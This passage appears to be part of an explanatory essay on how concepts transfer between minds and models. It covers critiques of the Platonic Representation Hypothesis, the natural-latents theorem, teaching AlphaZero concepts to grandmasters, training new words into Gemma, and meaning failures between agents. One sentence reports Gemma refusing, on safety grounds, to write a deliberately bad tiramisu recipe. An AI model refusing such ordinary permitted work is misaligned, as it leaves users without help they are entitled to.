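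Huh and colleagues' main measure compares the ten pictures most similar to a given picture in an image model with the ten captions most similar to its caption in a language model. The score is the share of those captions that belong to those pictures. Using 1,024 pictures with captions, they found that better language models scored higher when compared with image models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that with so few pictures, the nearest neighbours are often not very similar. Two models may both choose a picture of a car simply because there are few other cars. With more pictures, the image model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

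Koepke and colleagues tested this with one image model and one language model. The models shared an average of 1.35 of each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 pictures, but only 0.08 in a collection of 15 million. Agreement between two models of the same kind stayed stable, so the larger collection had not simply made the test impossible. Agreement between image and language models also held up when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of pictures as neighbours, which suggests that the models share broad categories but arrange items differently within them.

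Large networks can also look alike by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons for this. Some measures give higher similarity scores to networks with longer embeddings, even if the embeddings are unrelated. Networks with more layers also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the highest score. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that the pictures no longer matched their captions, and checked how high the scores were then.

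After this correction, most of the growing similarity in overall structure disappeared, but the overlap between neighbours remained. The networks agreed on which things were close together, but not on how close. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. Koepke and colleagues reply that among 1,024 pictures, even a picture's ten nearest neighbours reflect only broad categories.

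The correction is also open to question. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for the choice of the best layers can by itself remove the growth in overall similarity, so the networks may still be converging in that respect. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover near neighbours or the whole space.

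By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between networks "overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what they are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity between networks would not be enough to show what their representations are about. Likewise, the pairings that ABSURDIST finds are not enough to show what the paired concepts are about.

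There is good evidence that networks converge to some extent, especially when they learn from the same kind of data. This would explain why vec2vec worked so well between text programs and less well with CLIP. The structure that images and text share may be enough to match the concept of a car, but there is little evidence that it would match finer concepts, such as a particular make of car.

### When a translation is guaranteed

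These methods work only if two minds already have similar patterns. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. They study *latent variables*, quantities that an agent cannot observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe.

Suppose a mint makes equal numbers of two types of coin. One type lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and they look identical. Somebody takes a coin and tosses it 100 times, then another 100 times. Ann explains the results by the coin's type. Ben has his own latent variable, and she does not know what it is. Call the two batches of tosses X₁ and X₂, Ann's variable Λ_A and Ben's Λ_B. The theorem has three conditions:

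1. *Agreement.* Ann and Ben make the same predictions about the tosses, so P_A(X₁, X₂) = P_B(X₁, X₂).
2. *Mediation.* Each person's variable explains the whole connection between the batches. Once Ann knows the type, the first batch tells her nothing more about the second, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ_A) = P(X₁ | Λ_A) × P(X₂ | Λ_A). The same must hold for Λ_B.
3. *Redundancy.* Either batch alone is enough to work out Ann's variable, so Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some rules f₁ and f₂. Here both rules are to see whether most of the tosses were heads. With 100 tosses this is almost certain to give the right type.

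Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a *natural latent*. If Ann's variable is a natural latent, then Λ_A = g(Λ_B) for some rule g, so anyone who knew the value of Ben's variable could work out the value of hers.

To see why, suppose we know the value of Ben's variable. The two batches are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, since both give Ann's variable. If two independent quantities are always equal, neither can vary. Ben's variable must therefore determine Ann's.

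For example, Ben might explain the tosses by which of four machines made the coin, with two machines making each type of coin. His variable then determines Ann's, but not the reverse. If Ben's variable were also a natural latent, each would determine the other.

Ann also needs redundancy if she wants this guarantee to hold for every variable Ben might use. He could use the first batch as his variable, because once he knows it, it gives him no further information about the second. Ann's variable would then have to follow from the first batch alone. Ben could also use the second batch, so her variable would have to follow from that batch alone too.

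The theorem still holds approximately if its conditions do. Ann starts with one bit of uncertainty about the coin's type. If either batch alone would leave her with at most ε bits, and mediation holds exactly, then knowing Ben's variable would leave her with at most 2ε bits. With 100 tosses in each batch, ε is almost zero, but with only one it is about 0.47. In that case the theorem guarantees only that at most 0.94 bits remain, barely less than the one bit she started with.

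Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 tosses. The aim is to tell whether most of the first batch came up heads. Knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this on average, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

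### What the theorem leaves out

Many pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. A father's height and his son's are related, for example, but neither is enough to work out exactly what they have in common. Temperature is a useful natural latent for a gas that has settled down in a container. Any sizeable part of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature of the whole, and once the temperature is known, one part reveals almost nothing more about the details of another part far enough away.

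The first condition also requires a lot of agreement. Ann and Ben must make the same predictions about the tosses and divide them into the same two batches. The theorem does not apply if Ben thinks the mint makes only fair coins, or if his variable leaves part of the connection between the batches unexplained.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which variables. Their shared observations can help. For example, Ben can call a coin "dax" and toss it for Ann until she sees which type he means. An observer who knew only the distances between their concepts could not do this.

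Wentworth and Lorell also expect different minds to settle on natural latents, even though nothing guarantees it. A natural latent contains the least information that fully explains the connection between the observations, so it should suit an agent with limited memory. They point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies have already mostly worked out the possible meanings. This argument fits words like "dog" better than "three" or "blue", which children take much longer to learn.

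If Ben has been blind from birth, he makes no predictions about how the balls on the table look, so the theorem gives Ann no reason to expect that anything in his mind corresponds to her concept of red.

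## How one mind can teach another a concept it lacks

Matching concepts by their relations works only if each person already has a concept to match. Suppose Ann can tell when a wine is corked, meaning that a tainted cork has given it a musty smell, and Ben cannot. He has drunk corked wine before, but only thought it dull. As Augustine would have expected, the word "corked" alone won't help him, but Ann can teach him the concept in five steps:

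1. She works out what she is going by, which is the smell and not the colour or the age of the wine.
2. She chooses examples and contrasts. A corked bottle next to a sound bottle of the same wine is best. If she compared a corked red with a sound white, Ben might think she meant the colour.
3. Ben smells pairs of glasses, guesses which wine is corked, and finds out whether he was right.
4. She tests him on wines he has not tried before.
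5. If he sorts them nearly as she does, they can rely on the word "corked" without checking each time.

Ann may say the word earlier, but she can't assume that he means the same thing by it until he has passed the test. If he had no sense of smell, he would never get past the third step.

The first step is fairly easy for Ann but much harder when the teacher is a neural network, because perhaps nobody knows which cues the network relies on.

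### Finding a concept in a chess program

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the program that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

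For every chess position, each layer of AlphaZero's network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Geometrically, the weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the position's activations lie in that direction.

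To find the weights, the researchers compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered. They required the score to be higher at each step of the better sequence than in the worse ones, or lower if the plan was to avoid something. They also kept the total size of the weights as small as possible, which makes most of them zero. Suppose there were only three activations, with values of 2, 5 and 1 after a good move and 2, 1 and 3 after a bad one. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 would give scores of 5 and 1, so the second activation is enough to tell the moves apart.

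Many directions found in this way are useless, or stand for something people already know. The researchers therefore filtered them for two properties:

- *Teachability.* They collected other positions in which the same direction separated good play from bad. They used some of these to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in such positions, and tested it on the rest. It learned more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
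- *Novelty.* They tried to reconstruct each direction from patterns of activation in AlphaZero's own games, and then from patterns in games between human grandmasters. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave the more accurate reconstruction. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

Fewer than 2% of candidate concepts passed both filters. A concept that passes the novelty filter plays a larger part in AlphaZero's games than in human ones, but a human may still have thought of it before.

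### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters had all won world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero chose.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
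|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made it worthwhile to sacrifice the queen later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying the solutions, and two of four afterwards.

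The grandmasters never saw a name for any of the concepts. The researchers could describe this one only loosely, and they admit it is not clear exactly what its puzzles have in common. So the grandmasters may have learned to recognise something that nobody could yet put into words.

But how much they learned is uncertain. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. However, if eight gains and two losses produced a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The improvement is probably not just luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

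The study also describes no control group of human players, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that such strong players look for unusual moves anyway. They could have tested for this effect by having other grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, much as they trained their artificial students on random positions for comparison.

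Whether the concepts were new is also debatable, since provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are familiar ideas. But Locke's reader gets a new concept of a rainbow from familiar colours and shapes. If the grandmasters learned to recognise a kind of position they had overlooked, they gained a concept in much the same way.

Broader evidence that people learn from such programs comes from Go. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human players improved as they moved away from traditional strategies. It is harder to tell from this result which concepts they learned.

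### New words for machine concepts

A chess grandmaster can use a concept that has no name during a game, but will find it hard to discuss with anyone else. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and AI systems need new words for concepts that one side has and the other lacks.

Familiar words can also mislead. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a neural network that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and his co-authors would prefer a new word, because "sentiment" encourages people to assume the network's concept is the same as theirs. Ben made the same kind of mistake when he assumed that "bim" stood for a concept he already had.

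One objection is that people can describe any new concept in words they already know. The three authors accept that this may be possible, but reply that it would be tedious to describe a house every time one mentioned it, and that nobody could form "houseboat" without the word "house". This is a good argument for a short label, but it doesn't show that descriptions can't convey the concept.

Another objection is that AI systems' concepts will become more like people's as the systems improve. The authors answer that superhuman systems will widen the gap, because people do not know how to do what these systems do. That does not quite follow, since a program may outperform people by using the same concepts faster. Chess does provide some evidence of a gap, however. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network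 that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones.

### Training a word into a language model

A language model represents each word in its vocabulary with an embedding. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim added a new word to Google's model Gemma and adjusted only that word's embedding. In one trial, they wanted the word to express what Gemma itself treated as a good answer. They had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then trained the word's embedding on the best and worst answers.

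Gemma scored its own answers 3.8 on average when the prompt asked for "extremely good" ones in this new sense, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not good" ones. When the prompt asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds, which was informative because refusals were often the answers it scored lowest.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), using seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. For each concept, they trained a new word on example answers to 700 questions, with a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" attached to each question. When they tried the words on 100 other questions, the words produced, on average, 92% of the change in behaviour that the examples showed.

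They also asked Gemma what the new words meant, although it had never seen them defined. It described wrong answers, for instance, as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". A model can easily make up such an explanation, so the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether it had the same effect. They call this *plug-in evaluation*. The table shows how much of the change in the training examples each method produced. A figure above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the examples.

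| Kind of answer | New word | Long explanation | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long explanations worked well, but another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, composed them from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. The researchers suspect that Gemini sometimes drew on how Gemma was behaving in those answers rather than on Gemma's descriptions of the word.

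An explanation can also have the right effect without having the same meaning as the new word. The explanation for wrong answers asked for random words, strings of characters or refusals. It scored higher than the new word, but answering with gibberish is different from giving a plausible but false answer.

The synonyms were less reliable. For the word that meant frequent use of "like", Gemma produced "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which had almost no effect. The researchers had started training that word from the embedding of "single", so the synonyms may have reflected that starting point.

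Gemma suggested one odd synonym that did work, "lack", for the word that called for single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a *machine-only synonym*, because no person would understand it that way. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that a model asked about a new word sometimes made up further words, which the person then has to work out too.

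These experiments mostly taught Gemma a new label for something it could already do, such as flattering people or writing short answers, rather than a concept it lacked. Fodor thought much the same happens whenever people learn a word.

The most interesting exception was a word for answers that a Gemini model would rate as more probable than Gemma's usual ones. English has no word for this quality, and nobody knows exactly what it is. With the trained word, 67% of Gemma's answers had the quality, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. People could therefore use the word to ask for a quality they could not describe or understand.

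*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests how a person might learn such a concept from a model. The model would discuss the concept, give examples and set quizzes. The person would then have to predict how the model would classify new cases, which is the test Ann gave Ben with the wine.

### When agents needed an agreed list of concepts

Programs from different makers may also lack one another's concepts. In the 1990s, computer scientists developed a language called KQML so that such programs could exchange messages. According to *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, KQML's basic terms express an attitude to a message's content, for example by marking the message as an assertion or a request. A program could therefore recognise a message about a price as a question without having a concept of price.

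The designers had to supply the concepts separately. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) explain that agents using KQML needed to agree on the terms for whatever they were discussing. Computer scientists call a formal list of such terms, usually with the relations between them, an *ontology*. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which published a rival set of standards, openly assumed that any two conversing agents would share an ontology.

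Designers can give agents a shared set of concepts in advance if the same people design all the agents, or if everyone adopts their list. For example, *A Distributed Multi-agent Market Place for HPC Compute Cycle Resource Trading* (2015) describes agents that buy and sell computing time. Their designers wrote the concepts needed for requesting quotations into the software.

A FIPA message could name its ontology, but *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) objects that this was only a label and gave agents with different ontologies no way to reconcile them. FIPA did propose an optional "ontology agent" that could help other agents choose a shared ontology or translate between two. According to *FIPA Ontologies*, this agent was required to store the relations between ontologies, but not to work them out.

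*Ontology alignment* is the attempt to work out which concepts in one system correspond to which in another. Suppose a hotel's program has a concept called "rate" and a travel agency's program has one called "price". An alignment program might match them because the words have similar meanings, because both belong to a room, or because both programs attach them to the same bookings. If "rate" excludes breakfast and "price" includes it, only comparing the bookings will reveal the difference. Agents can also negotiate, each accepting or rejecting proposed matches until they have a list both can use.

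Neither method is enough if the hotel's program has a concept of half board and the agency's program has nothing like it. The hotel can define half board as a room with breakfast and one other meal, but this works only if the agency's program already has concepts of rooms and meals.

### Whether natural language solves the problem

Agents built on language models can talk to each other in English, so nobody has to write an ontology first. They have also learned from much of the same text and can ask each other what they mean.

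Newer protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent, mainly make sure that messages arrive in the right format. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 protocols and found little support for clarifying or checking meaning. An agent told to "Book a flight to Springfield" may ask which Springfield, but the protocol does not require it to.

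*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues that natural language cannot guarantee shared meaning, because different internal states can produce the same sentence. But people's internal states can also differ in this way, and the difference does no harm if the states lead to the same judgements. It is more useful to look at how often agents actually misunderstand each other.

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each saw about half the squares and had to agree on every move in ordinary language. Nearly all the models did worse working with a copy of themselves than working alone with both halves of the map. In one game between two copies of Grok-3, one gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The agents did not notice the mismatch immediately because the start,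 (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same either way.

A clear opening message helped. OpenAI's o3 tended to begin by defining its coordinates and stating where the maze started. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 together when o3 sent the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more careful.

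Rewording can also change what a single model does. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, tested ten models and found that paraphrases and synonyms made the models' answers inconsistent about 20 percentage points more often than layout changes or irrelevant additions did. So an agent that words the same task differently may get a different result from the agent it asks.

Most failures in teams of agents seem to have other causes, however. *AgentWorld* (2026) classified 61 communication failures among agents that had to make things together. In the most common type, with 23 cases, agents repeated old information or asked questions that others had already answered. Only nine were factual errors, such as calling gold ore "goldnugget" when the smith needed exactly "goldore".

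In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 debates between LLM agents that ended in a wrong answer. In 94.9% of them, the agents failed to recover from a mistake or make use of a correction. Teams that mixed different models had more communication failures than teams of identical ones, as one would expect if identical models interpret messages more similarly. But communication failures here include much more than misunderstandings about what words mean.

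### Testing words before relying on them

In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) measured differences in word meaning directly. They worried that one agent might tell another to flag "high-risk" cases, meaning any cause for concern, and the other might take it to mean only severe ones. Both would think they were following the same policy.

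Their method is to ask both agents whether a word applies to each of a series of cases, and to approve the word for important messages only if the agents rarely contradict each other. To be 95% confident that the true rate of contradiction is at most 5%, their formula requires at least 52 cases on which both agents give a definite answer, even if they never disagree.

The researchers tried this on two versions of a small language model trained to judge online content differently. Of six words, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. Disagreement on new cases fell from 5.3% with all six words to 2.6% with these two. But the agents could then no longer rely on "harmful", "misleading", "spam" or "escalate", which a moderator can hardly work without. The test also covers only single words, so two agents that agree on "high" and on "risk" may still disagree on "high-risk".

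Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that agents could recover a rejected word by adopting the usage of whichever agent has applied it more decisively, then retaking the test on new cases. They do not specify how the other agent would learn that usage. That agent could start with examples the two disagreed on.
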